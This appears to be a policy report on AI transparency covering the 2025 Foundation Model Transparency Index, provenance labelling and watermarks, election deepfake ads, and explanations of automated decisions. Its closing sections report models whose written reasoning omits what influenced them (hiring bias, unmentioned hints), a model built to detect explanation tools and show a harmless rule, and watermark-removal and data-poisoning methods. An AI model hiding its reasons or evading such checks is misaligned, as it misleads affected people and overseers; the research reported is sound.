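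Google wrote a longer answer but received no credit. It said it used "most of these industry methods" and gave examples of the data, such as web documents, code and images. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* records that the scorers objected because Google had not used the list of methods and because the words "for example" left it unclear whether the description was complete.

OpenAI repeated a sentence from its o3 and o4-mini system card. The sentence mentions public information, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the scorers judged that it did not clearly state the exact methods.

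These decisions depend on exact wording. OpenAI had disclosed quite a lot, but its sentence describes the datasets as "including" these sources, which lets a company leave out an awkward one without writing anything false. Readers can tell from IBM's answer that IBM does not train on its customers' data, but they can't work out from Google's phrase "most of these industry methods" which ones Google avoids.

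A company can also earn points by disclosing that it does not do something. IBM said it had used no customer data and no new data from human workers, which satisfied five indicators, including one on how much such workers are paid. This is reasonable because the public learns something from a clear "no", but it makes a high score easier for developers that build models in simpler ways.

### The 2025 scores

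| Company | Score, 2025 | Change since 2024 | Who wrote the report | Weights of the scored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company | Open |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company | Closed |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company | Open |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Researchers | Closed |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company | Closed |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company | Closed |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company | Closed |
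| DeepSeek | 32 | Not scored in 2024 | Researchers | Open |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company | Open |
| Alibaba | 26 | Not scored in 2024 | Researchers | Open |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Researchers | Closed |
| Midjourney | 14 | Not scored in 2024 | Researchers | Closed |
| xAI | 14 | Not scored in 2024 | Researchers | Closed |

Wan and colleagues also give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in one passage, but only the figures in the table fit their published average.

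Companies disclosed least about their training data. They satisfied 15% of the indicators on the data's properties, such as its size and languages, and 31% of those on where it came from. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has reported many deals between AI developers and publishers.

The thirteen companies satisfied 26% of the indicators on computing power. Nine named the supplier of their computing power, which is often the company itself. Only IBM and Writer, a developer that sells to businesses, disclosed how much computing power they had used to train their models and what the models had cost. IBM's cost about $10 million and Writer's $7 million to $8 million. Ten companies published nothing on the energy, emissions or water involved in training.

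Companies tell the public little about who uses their models after release and with what results. They satisfied 25% of the indicators on usage data and 29% of those on the model's impact, and none gave detailed figures for how much people used its flagship model. Anthropic disclosed more than most by publishing an analysis of a million conversations with Claude. IBM and Writer said that they themselves lacked data from the businesses that run their models.

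Companies disclosed much more about their rules for customers. All thirteen published terms of use and a list of forbidden uses. These documents protect companies in disputes, so companies would probably publish them even without a commitment to transparency.

### What system cards leave out

Developers largely decide what goes in a system card. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported that an AI governance expert called Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief, according to Fortune (2025).

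The better cards concentrate on safety. Ten indicators cover a model's risks and the safeguards built into it. Anthropic and OpenAI each satisfied seven, more than any other company except IBM, which satisfied nine. But Anthropic and OpenAI satisfied none of the nine indicators on computing power and none of the five on the properties of training data. Writer came second overall, with 72 points to OpenAI's 35, but it satisfied only four of the ten indicators on risks and safeguards, so someone worried about misuse would probably learn more from OpenAI.

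How companies rank depends heavily on which questions the researchers include. The study of the White House commitments asked about practices such as red-teaming and bug bounties, and OpenAI came well ahead of IBM. By contrast, a third of the transparency index is about how companies build their models.

Even on safety and performance, companies publish claims more often than the information needed to check them. Twelve of the thirteen reported how well their models did on capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

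No company adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with its training data. A model trained on the questions can score well without being able to solve new ones. The OECD's principle calls for information on what systems can and cannot do, but without knowing the overlap, readers can't tell how well a high score reflects a model's abilities.

Companies disclosed less about risks than about capabilities. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Eight companies described the safeguards they had trained into their models, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well these worked. Companies have an obvious incentive to publish good capability scores, which help sell a product, and to withhold information about its risks, which may help someone sue.

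### Has transparency really declined?

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports a fall in transparency from 58 to 40 points but cautions that the criteria had changed. The headline gives too little weight to that caution.

The researchers scored a different set of companies in 2025. The four new ones, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5 points. The nine companies scored in both years averaged 49 in 2025, five or six points lower than in 2024. So about two-thirds of the reported fall came from the change in companies.

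The researchers also wrote the 2025 reports for Anthropic and Mistral, which had filed their own in 2024. Among the seven companies that filed in both years, the average score fell by only one or two points. That average makes the industry look better than it was because it excludes Anthropic and Mistral, which became less transparent by declining to file. The share of invited companies that agreed to file fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

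The questions changed even more than the companies did. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and nine stayed the same. Many became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for.

But some indicators became easier to meet. Companies had to name only their five largest data sources instead of all of them. They could sometimes earn a point by explaining that another company held the information, or that a contract prevented them from sharing it. Wan and colleagues did not rescore the 2024 reports under the new rules, so the overall effect of these changes is unknown.

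The fairest test would put the same questions to the same companies. Wan and colleagues looked at how the nine companies had answered the nine unchanged indicators, but gave examples instead of an average score. The examples still show that some companies disclosed less:

- AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024, 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text), but not in 2025.
- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024, but named nobody in 2025.
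- Meta gave the number of chips it had used in 2024. In 2025 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours of use.

Stricter scoring cannot explain the first of these, because the question about data size had hardly changed since the 2024 edition, as the entry in Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) shows. Meta's change is less clearly a loss, because chip-hours are arguably a better guide to computing power than the number of chips. However, Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

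The drop in Mistral's score from 55 to 18 partly reflects a change in business strategy. In 2024 the researchers scored Mistral 7B, which anyone could download. Mistral's flagship in 2025 was Medium 3, a closed model, and the company met none of the indicators on how that model was built.

The evidence supports a modest average decline among the companies scored in both years, not an industry-wide fall of 17 points. Meta's and Mistral's scores fell steeply, and OpenAI's fell less. The six companies scored in all three editions averaged about seven points more in 2025 than in 2023. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 66 and Amazon from 12 to 39, while Meta and OpenAI dropped from the top two places among the six to the bottom two.

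The rise from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024 should also be interpreted carefully. In 2023, the researchers searched for public information themselves. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored only the developers that agreed to file reports, 14 of the 19 contacted. The questions were the same, but the companies had more control over the evidence in 2024.

In the 2024 reports, though, companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of it was minor, such as confirmation that they had not used human workers to create data, but several companies revealed how much computing power they had used. They disclosed this information in response to researchers' requests, which is fairly strong evidence that the requests led to additional disclosure. The evidence that the White House commitments did so is weaker.

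The researchers do not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December 2026, so the latest scores describe models that were flagships in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Wan and colleagues expect scores for training data to rise because European law now requires developers to publish a summary of it.

### Why companies withhold information

Competition is the reason companies give most plainly for withholding information. Anthropic gave the same answer to 27 of the 100 questions, saying that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected the company's competitive advantages. Google argued that figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's design and training data, could help rivals work out its methods.

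Copyright is another likely reason developers withhold information, especially about training data. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion in 2025, and a detailed list of sources could give other rights holders the evidence they need to sue. Wan and colleagues cite copyright lawsuits as a reason for secrecy, but they don't list copyright among the reasons Google gave.

Google relied heavily on a security argument instead. It said attackers who know what data a model is trained on can tamper with that data, which is called data poisoning. For example, if a developer names the websites it uses, someone could plant misleading text on them before the developer trains its next model.

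This is a good argument against publishing a full list of sources, but a poor one against disclosing the number of tokens in the data, to one significant figure, or how much of the data was in English. Google answered "We do not disclose this" to both of those questions, without using the argument.

Companies that cite security as a reason for secrecy can disclose more than they sometimes suggest. Anthropic and Google described how they protect their model weights from theft, one of the most sensitive subjects in the index. Eight of the thirteen companies earned this point, some by publishing the information for the first time. In the study of the White House commitments, most companies had published nothing that earned credit. The two assessments covered different sets of companies and used different criteria, but some companies seem to have stayed quiet mainly because nobody had asked them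 directly.

The main reply to these reasons is that a few companies disclose far more without obvious harm. IBM answered every question about how it built its model, and IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* calls transparency one of the model's selling points. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which ranked first, second and third in the index, all sell mainly to other companies, yet another company declined to take part, saying that this kind of transparency did not suit a business with such customers.

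This reply is only partly convincing. IBM's model cost about $10 million and was not among the most capable, so rivals had little to gain from copying it. A company with the most capable model has more to lose by describing how it was made. Wan and colleagues also note that developers disclosed least about the models thought to have used the most computing power.

The competition argument is strongest for withholding training methods and the exact scale of a frontier model. It is much weaker for withholding facts that the same companies used to publish, such as OpenAI's supplier of computing power. It does not explain why a company would withhold its risk test results, since some of the fiercest competitors in the industry publish theirs.

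### Open weights and disclosure

People often call developers transparent if they release their models' weights. The five developers whose flagship models had open weights did score higher, averaging 50 points compared with 35 for the eight with closed models.

However, IBM and AI21 Labs account for all of this difference. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged just under 30, less than the closed developers. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, even though both gave away models that people use worldwide.

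Anyone who has a model's weights can see how large the model is and how its parts fit together, and all five open developers satisfied at least three of the four indicators on basic information about the model. But the weights do not contain a list of the training data, a record of which risks the developer tested for, or information about who uses the model. Alibaba satisfied none of the ten indicators on risks and safeguards, and DeepSeek satisfied two.

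Outsiders can run their own safety tests on an open model more freely than on a closed one, but only after its release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights.

The two Chinese companies' scores may be slightly too low. A Chinese-speaking researcher did an extra search, but the team accepts that it may have missed material and that its indicators may reflect American assumptions. For example, Chinese companies may work with their government in ways that the indicators do not cover.

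### What a high score proves

The researchers score what companies say without checking whether it is true. For example, IBM reported that training took about 5.7 × 10²³ calculations, a figure it got by multiplying the hours its chips had run by the calculations they performed per hour. Readers can check the multiplication but have to trust IBM for both numbers. The figure is also for Granite 3.0, although the researchers list Granite 3.3 as the model they scored.

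IBM has given outsiders more access than other developers have. It named an auditing firm that had direct access to its training data while certifying the company against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. IBM also earned a point for describing its data in enough detail for others to replicate it, but the scoring rules exempt data that a company developed itself. Some of IBM's datasets are its own and not public, so the point does not mean that outsiders could rebuild the whole collection.

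IBM's score also rose partly because the company learned how to answer the questions. The researchers supplied sample answers for the first time in 2025, and Wan and colleagues found that almost all of IBM's answers followed the samples' format. The researchers disclose that Stanford's AI institute has partnerships with IBM and Google, and say these did not influence the results. They have published the companies' answers and the reasons for the scores, so readers can check for favouritism.

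A high transparency score is not evidence that a model is safe either. IBM reported that its model scored 0.81 out of 1 on a test of whether it leaks personal information, where higher is better. IBM earned a point for publishing this result and would have earned the same point for publishing a score of 0.2. A developer could satisfy all ten indicators on risks and safeguards while reporting that its safeguards barely work. Customers and regulators would then know about the problem, but someone would still have to act on it.

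## Labelling content made with AI

The OECD principles call on companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. A chatbot's operator can do this with a line in the chat window. Labelling an AI-made video is harder, because people download it, edit it and post it on sites unconnected to the tool that made it. The information has to stay with the video, and the site where people watch the video has to display that information.

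Developers label AI-made content mainly by attaching a signed record to the file or hiding a watermark in the content itself. Viewers benefit only if a label appears on their screen. At the end of 2024, companies scored higher on provenance than on any other White House commitment, but those scores were based on what companies had published about their techniques.

### Signed records

The most widely used standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Companies often call the records Content Credentials. For an AI-made image, the process works roughly like this:

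1. The image generator writes a record, known as a manifest, that states which software made the image and that the software was a generative model.
2. It calculates a hash of the image, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the content, and adds it to the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the company.
4. It stores the manifest inside the image file.
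5. Later, a viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If both match, the manifest is genuine and nobody has changed the image since.

An editing program that supports the standard can add a second manifest that describes the edit and refers back to the first.

The cryptography is strong, but anyone can delete the manifest. A screenshot creates a new file without one. Social media platforms usually compress uploaded images and save them as new files, which removes the manifest unless the platform's engineers have arranged to keep it. Platforms also have a good reason to remove attached data, since it can include where someone took a photo. They could read the manifest first and show a label, but that takes extra work.

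The Brennan Center described C2PA's marks as "trivially easy to remove in seconds". Google, in its reply to the center, called the same data "tamper-evident". Both descriptions are accurate. Software that checks this data can detect that someone has altered it, but cannot distinguish an AI image without the data from a photo taken with an old camera.

A valid signature shows who signed the record, but it doesn't prove that the record is true. If someone uses a camera that supports C2PA to photograph an AI-made picture on a screen, the new file will have a valid signature from a real camera.

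### Hidden watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot. Google's SynthID, one of the best-known systems, uses a neural network to change an image's pixels in ways people can't see. A second network learns to detect the pattern, even after someone has cropped or compressed the image.

A watermark in text is hidden in the choice of words. A language model usually has several reasonable options for the next word. The watermarking software uses a secret key and the preceding words to give each option a score that looks random, then nudges the model towards options with high scores. Someone with the key can recalculate the scores and check whether they are higher than chance would explain.

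Suppose each word scores either 0 or 1. Ordinary text would average 0.5, and watermarked text might average 0.55. In a passage of *n* words, the average varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√*n*. For 1,000 words that is 0.016, so the watermarked passage is more than three standard deviations above normal, which is fairly strong evidence of a watermark. For a 50-word post it is 0.07, so the difference of 0.05 could easily be chance. Text watermarks are therefore weakest on the short posts that people share most. Paraphrasing also removes them, because it replaces the high-scoring words.

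Image watermarks last longer but can still fail. An attacker can add noise to a picture and have another AI model reconstruct it, which may destroy the watermark while leaving the picture looking much the same. The Brennan Center wrote only that SynthID "purports to be resilient" to removal.

Reading a watermark also requires the right detector. A detector for Google's watermark can't identify images from generators that use a different watermark or none. When developers publish their model weights, users can also run the model without the watermarking step. The code released with early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, added the watermark after the model had generated the image, and users could delete the line of code that did this.

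The two techniques fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. Amazon told the Brennan Center that it used both for still images. Schrantz wrote that Amazon's image and video generators both added invisible watermarks, but mentioned C2PA data only for the image generator.

### The Munich accord

Technology companies made their most prominent promise about AI-made content at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, in a year when more than four billion people could vote in national elections. The twenty original signatories, listed in Baker McKenzie's *Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, included developers such as Google, OpenAI and Stability AI, and platforms such as Meta, TikTok and X. The number later rose to 27. It mattered that both developers and platforms signed, because a developer can mark a video, but only the platform can show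 viewers a label.

The text, published as the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), concerns convincing AI-made audio, video and images that deceptively show candidates or election officials doing or saying things they did not, or that mislead people about how to vote. It contains eight commitments. In short, the companies would:

1. develop ways to identify AI-made content, such as watermarks and signed records
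2. assess how people could misuse their models
3. try to detect deceptive election content on their platforms
4. respond to it appropriately
5. share tools and good practice with each other
6. tell the public how they deal with such content
7. consult civil society and academics
8. support public education

The promise about marking content is weak. Companies agreed to work "toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate" to realistic content that users make with their models. A company that was working on this could keep the promise without marking a single image. Platforms agreed only to "seek" to address the content they detected, and labels were one of several things this "may include".

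The accord also left out models intended mainly for business customers, and its commitments ran only "through 2024". PBS reported that the vague terms and the lack of binding requirements had probably helped to attract such a varied group of companies. Three months later, according to CyberScoop, policymakers and researchers were already warning that they had not seen enough concrete action.

The accord's original commitments had expired by the US midterm campaign of 2026. In June 2026, Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) asked technology companies to label AI content and commit to the accord for future elections.

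### What the signatories reported

A year after the signing, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined what the 27 companies had reported. The companies had three opportunities to report. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024, and 85% gave him some information. Fewer than half sent an update for the accord's website that September. The Brennan Center asked all 27 for more information in December, and 12 replied.

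The center rated each company on each commitment as met, partly met, or not met, then combined the best ratings from the three sets of answers. Across the three sets, companies covered an average of only 66% of the commitments.

| Company | What the Brennan Center found |
|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok | Answered all three requests and reported progress on several commitments |
| ElevenLabs, LG AI Research | Answered all three requests |
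| Anthropic | Covered seven of the eight commitments in its reply to Warner, leaving out public education |
| X | Told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" but did not describe specific measures |
| Stability AI | Cited its membership of an industry initiative without saying what it had contributed |
| Arm | Exempt from some commitments because it designs processors |

The Brennan Center acknowledged that these ratings measure how well companies reported. According to its appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), its researchers accepted every claim as truthful without checking it against outside information. About two-thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had not submitted a report.

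Google's ratings on public education depended heavily on how it described what was presumably much the same media literacy work. In its update for the accord's website, Google wrote that it supported media literacy efforts, and the center rated the commitment partly met. In its letter to Warner, Google described information panels and a €25 million contribution to media literacy, and the center gave it full marks.

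Even a company's failure to answer the Brennan Center's email is hard to interpret. The sixth commitment was to be transparent with the public, which a platform could do by publishing a good policy, even if it ignored the email.

The center recommended that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, supervised by experts from universities and civil society. This would address the main weakness, but outsiders can test labelling without an audit by posting an AI-made video and checking whether it is labelled.

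### Testing the labels

Several people tested this in 2025, and the platforms did poorly. The *Washington Post* uploaded a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight social media platforms that October. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where viewers had to look for it. One video is a tiny sample, but the test was fairly easy because the video carried C2PA data that any of the platforms could have read.

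Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger test the same year. It published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos across Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and found that the platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools. This is the most damaging result because neither company could blame another developer for leaving the content unmarked or using a watermark it couldn't read.

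Some content made with AI has no mark for a platform to find. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found that only 38% had adequate watermarking. Many generators come from small companies that never signed the accord, so this figure does not show how many signatories broke their promises. But a platform relying entirely on developers' marks would miss much of the AI content that people upload.

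A label appears only if the generator marks the content, the mark survives, the platform reads it and the platform chooses to display a label. If each of these four steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 41% of AI-made content would be labelled. The companies at each step could therefore report good progress while most AI-made content remained unlabelled.

These tests cover only a few platforms and generators, and companies may have improved since. But the tests measure what the platforms did, so they are better evidence than the companies' own reports.

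### AI in the 2026 midterm campaign

People who use AI tools can also label their content themselves. A political campaign knows when it has used AI to make an ad, so it needs no detector and can disclose this in a line of text on the screen. The Munich accord mentioned the need for "responsible campaign practices", but campaigns did not sign it.

By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that more than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI. Campaigns and outside groups had spent over $137 million on the videos, compared with less than $50,000 on AI-made ads in the 2024 elections. Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81% of the videos.

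Disclosure seems to have become less common as the ads spread. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* reports that 48% of the 33 ads found by May (16 ads) had a disclaimer. By October, fewer than 66 of the 220 had one. If the researchers counted disclaimers the same way both times, at most about 50 of the 187 ads added since May had one, or roughly 27%.

The real labelling rate may be even lower. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the researchers followed news reports, watched for visual signs of AI and searched for ads with an AI disclaimer. Searching for disclaimers finds many labelled ads, but the researchers could easily miss a subtle AI-made ad without one.

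However, some of the 220 videos were not deceptive and only used AI in place of stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Others showed opponents saying things they never said. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, ran an ad in which an AI-made version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered a fabricated monologue. Leaving out the label matters much more when a video invents an opponent's words.

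### Which ads had to disclose AI

No federal law specifically regulates AI in political ads. Four states ban certain deepfakes, 27 more require some disclosure and 19 have no rule, according to Higginbotham (2026), in *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri*. Kansas and Missouri are among the 19, so at least 13 of the ads that Wesleyan tracked were under no state rule. The following cases from 2026 show how much the position varied, though the videos from the other states are not necessarily among the 220:

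| State | Rule on AI in political ads | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas | None | Ten tracked ads, at a cost of about $7 million |
| Missouri | None | Three tracked ads, at a cost of about $1.5 million |
| New York | Disclosure required | Bruce Blakeman, a candidate for governor, ran an ad with AI versions of his opponent and the mayor of New York City, and no AI disclosure |
| Oregon | Disclosure required | The state investigated videos by Jonathan Lockwood, a candidate for Congress |
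| Texas | Deepfakes banned in the 30 days before an election | Senator John Cornyn posted an undisclosed AI video of a rival about six weeks before the primary |
| California | Disclosure required if the content is meant to harm a candidate or deceive voters | Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, posted unlabelled AI videos |

The New York case is the clearest apparent breach. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes a 43-second video in which AI-made versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani chat in a park. The ad disclosed in small text that Blakeman's campaign had paid for it, but never mentioned AI. The state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August.

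In Oregon, OPB (2026) called Lockwood a test case for a two-year-old law. He had already lost his primary when OPB published its report in July. Any state penalty would come after voters had made their choice without the information the law was meant to give them.

An unlabelled ad can also be legal in a state that has a law on AI-made political ads. PolitiFact reported that a group had posted several AI-made ads mocking Talarico about six months before the election, while the Texas ban covers only the last 30 days. In California, Pratt may not have needed to label his videos if he did not intend to harm a candidate or deceive voters, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. The 70% figure therefore measures how many campaigns did not disclose their use of AI, and the share that broke the law must be considerably smaller.

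Facebook, Instagram and YouTube have their own rules requiring disclosure in some political ads, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). An online ad in Kansas could therefore need a label even though a television ad there would not. Colorado and Washington also require a label in the file's metadata, but uploading a file often removes this kind of label.

A campaign can also comply in a way that helps few viewers. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* describes a realistic deepfake ad labelled "AI-generated" in an easy-to-miss font in the lower right-hand corner. Counting disclosures would not distinguish that ad from one with a clear warning.

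The campaign offers little support for relying on voluntary labelling. Adding a disclaimer is easy, but an attack ad may work less well if it admits that the scene is fake. Campaigns therefore had a reason to leave their ads unlabelled, and most did. The evidence that weak disclosure laws work is not much better, although we can't tell how many ads would have gone unlabelled without them.

### What labels do to beliefs

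Labels change how people judge content, but often less than hoped. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was only a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

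One drawback of labelling is that people seem to treat "made with AI" as a warning about accuracy, when it only describes how the content was made. An honest campaign may therefore lose some trust by labelling an accurate ad, and a dishonest one can avoid that loss by leaving the label off.

Labelling persuasive writing as AI-generated may not change how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. Some participants saw a label saying an AI wrote the message, some saw one saying a human expert did, and others saw no label. The messages moved people's views by nearly ten percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that. Most participants believed the labels, so disbelief does not explain the result. The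 result is also not obviously a failure of labelling, because the quality of an argument does not depend on whether a machine wrote it.

Fake video is more worrying because it works by making viewers believe they are watching something that happened. Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), showed people deepfakes of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, even after a specific warning that the video was fake. Some did so even though they believed the warning. Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that AI-made political ads might have a similar effect on voters who recognise them as AI.

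These experiments put the label where participants would see it, but campaigns and platforms often do not. A notice in a YouTube description or in tiny print probably has a smaller effect. If only some AI content is labelled, viewers who get used to the labels may also take an unlabelled fake for a real recording. Ridout was also concerned about the opposite reaction, in which voters stop believing anything, including real videos.

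## Explaining automated decisions to the people they affect

When an automated system turns someone down for a loan, a job or a benefit, they need to know more than that a machine was involved. Under the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, they should get plain information on what led to the decision, where this is feasible and useful, and enough information to challenge it.

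Explaining automated decisions falls mainly to deployers such as banks, employers and government departments. Some deployers have published policies on AI, but there is very little evidence on how many explain individual decisions or let people appeal against them.

### Two explanations of one refusal

Suppose a lender gives applicants two points for every 10,000 of annual income and takes away three for each missed payment:

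score = 2 × income in tens of thousands − 3 × missed payments

An applicant needs 5 points for approval. Someone who earns 40,000 and has missed two payments gets 8 points for income and loses 6 for the missed payments. Their total is 2, so the lender turns them down.

One way to explain this is *attribution*, which divides the result among the facts that went into it. The lender compares the applicant with a reference applicant, here someone who earns 50,000 and has never missed a payment. That person scores 10, eight points more than the applicant. The applicant's lower income accounts for two of those points and the missed payments for six. The lender could therefore tell the applicant that the missed payments lowered the score three times as much as the income did.

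Another way to explain the decision is with a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a change that would have reversed it. With one fewer missed payment, the applicant would have scored 8 − 3 = 5. With an income of 55,000 and the same two missed payments, they would have scored 11 − 6 = 5. Either change would have been enough for approval.

Attribution shows which facts counted most, but not how close the applicant came to getting the loan. A counterfactual gives them a change to aim for. If that change is one fewer missed payment, and one will drop off their credit record next year, they know it is worth waiting. But the lender chooses which counterfactuals to mention. If it mentions only a higher income, an applicant with a wrongly recorded missed payment won't learn that correcting the record would have got them the loan.

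To challenge the decision, the applicant also needs to know what data the lender used. If the lender writes that it counted two missed payments and the applicant missed only one, the applicant can point out the error and use the counterfactual to show that the error changed the outcome.

Neither explanation is much help to an applicant who thinks three points is too harsh a penalty for a missed payment. They would need evidence on how well missed payments predict default, which is in the lender's files. They would also need someone at the lender with the authority to change the decision.

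Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017, partly because a company can give them without revealing how its model works. This makes them practical for companies that treat their models as trade secrets. It also means that a lender with an unfair model can give an applicant an accurate counterfactual.

### Why attributions can disagree

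Even with a formula this simple, the attribution depends on the reference applicant. Suppose the lender instead compares the applicant with someone who earns 30,000 and has missed one payment, and so scores 3. The applicant's income now counts for +2 and their missed payments for −3. Their income has gone from a reason for the refusal to a point in their favour, even though the applicant and the formula are the same.

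Attribution gets harder when the facts interact. Suppose the lender still gives two points per 10,000 of income, but cuts that rate by half a point for each missed payment. The applicant now gets one point per 10,000, or 4 in total, and still doesn't get the loan. The original reference applicant, with an income of 50,000 and no missed payments, still scores 10. There are several reasonable ways to divide the difference of six points:

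| Method | Income | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the reference applicant and change one fact at a time | −2 | −5 | −7 |
| Start from the refused applicant and restore one fact at a time | −1 | −4 | −5 |
| Change both facts in turn, and average over the two possible orders | −1.5 | −4.5 | −6 |

The last method gives Shapley values, which come from a way of sharing out winnings in game theory. Only this method, of the three, gives numbers that add up to the actual difference, which is a good reason to prefer it. But the two facts produced part of the difference together, and splitting that part equally between them is a convention.

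Lenders' real models may use dozens or hundreds of facts. Twenty facts have about a million combinations, so the popular tool SHAP usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of them or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model. Another tool, LIME, makes many small random changes to the applicant's details, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP and LIME therefore measure slightly different things and can rank different facts as most important.

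In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues tested how often explanation methods disagree. They applied six methods to models trained on four datasets, including loan records and criminal risk assessments. The methods often disagreed about which facts mattered most and in what order. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had come across such disagreements in their own work. Practitioners often resolved them with improvised rules, such as relying on the method they knew best.

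This gives deployers some freedom to choose the explanation they prefer. A lender that doesn't want to tell applicants that their postcode counted against them could look for an explanation method that ranks postcode lower.

Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a company could also deliberately make the tools produce misleading explanations. One of their models based loan decisions on gender when it received real applications, but switched to a harmless rule when it received the artificial applications that LIME and SHAP generate. The tools could then give the harmless rule as the explanation, though the method worked better against LIME than SHAP. The study did not show that lenders do this, but an applicant who saw only the explanation could not tell if one did.

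Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that organisations should avoid the problem by making high-stakes decisions with models that people can read directly. The loan formula is one such model, because the lender can show the applicant the calculation. Rudin argues that complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones when the data consists of meaningful, well-organised facts. Her argument is strong for credit scoring, where the data usually comes in that form, but weaker for an employer sorting thousands of CVs, because someone or something has to turn the text into facts before a simple formula can use them.

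### When a language model gives its reasons

An employer can also ask a language model to read a CV, recommend whether to interview the candidate, and explain why. The explanation is much easier to read than a table of attributions, but the model generates it as text, and it may leave out something that affected the recommendation. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer.

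One way to test whether a model's explanation reflects what influenced its decision is to change one detail, check whether the decision changes, and then look for that detail in the explanation. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave several leading models realistic hiring tasks and varied the apparent race and gender of the candidates on the CVs. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates, but the models' written reasoning gave no sign that race or gender had played a part. A rejected candidate who asked for an explanation would have read only about their skills and experience.

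In the same year, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and these rates may not apply to current ones.

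METR replied in August 2025 that such tests make written reasoning look less informative than it is. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, so the hint's absence from the reasoning is not very surprising. When METR used hints so complicated that the models had to work through them, the reasoning almost always showed that they had.

This is reassuring for people who monitor models for elaborate misbehaviour, which requires a lot of reasoning, but much less so for job applicants, because a name can influence a model's output without any reasoning.

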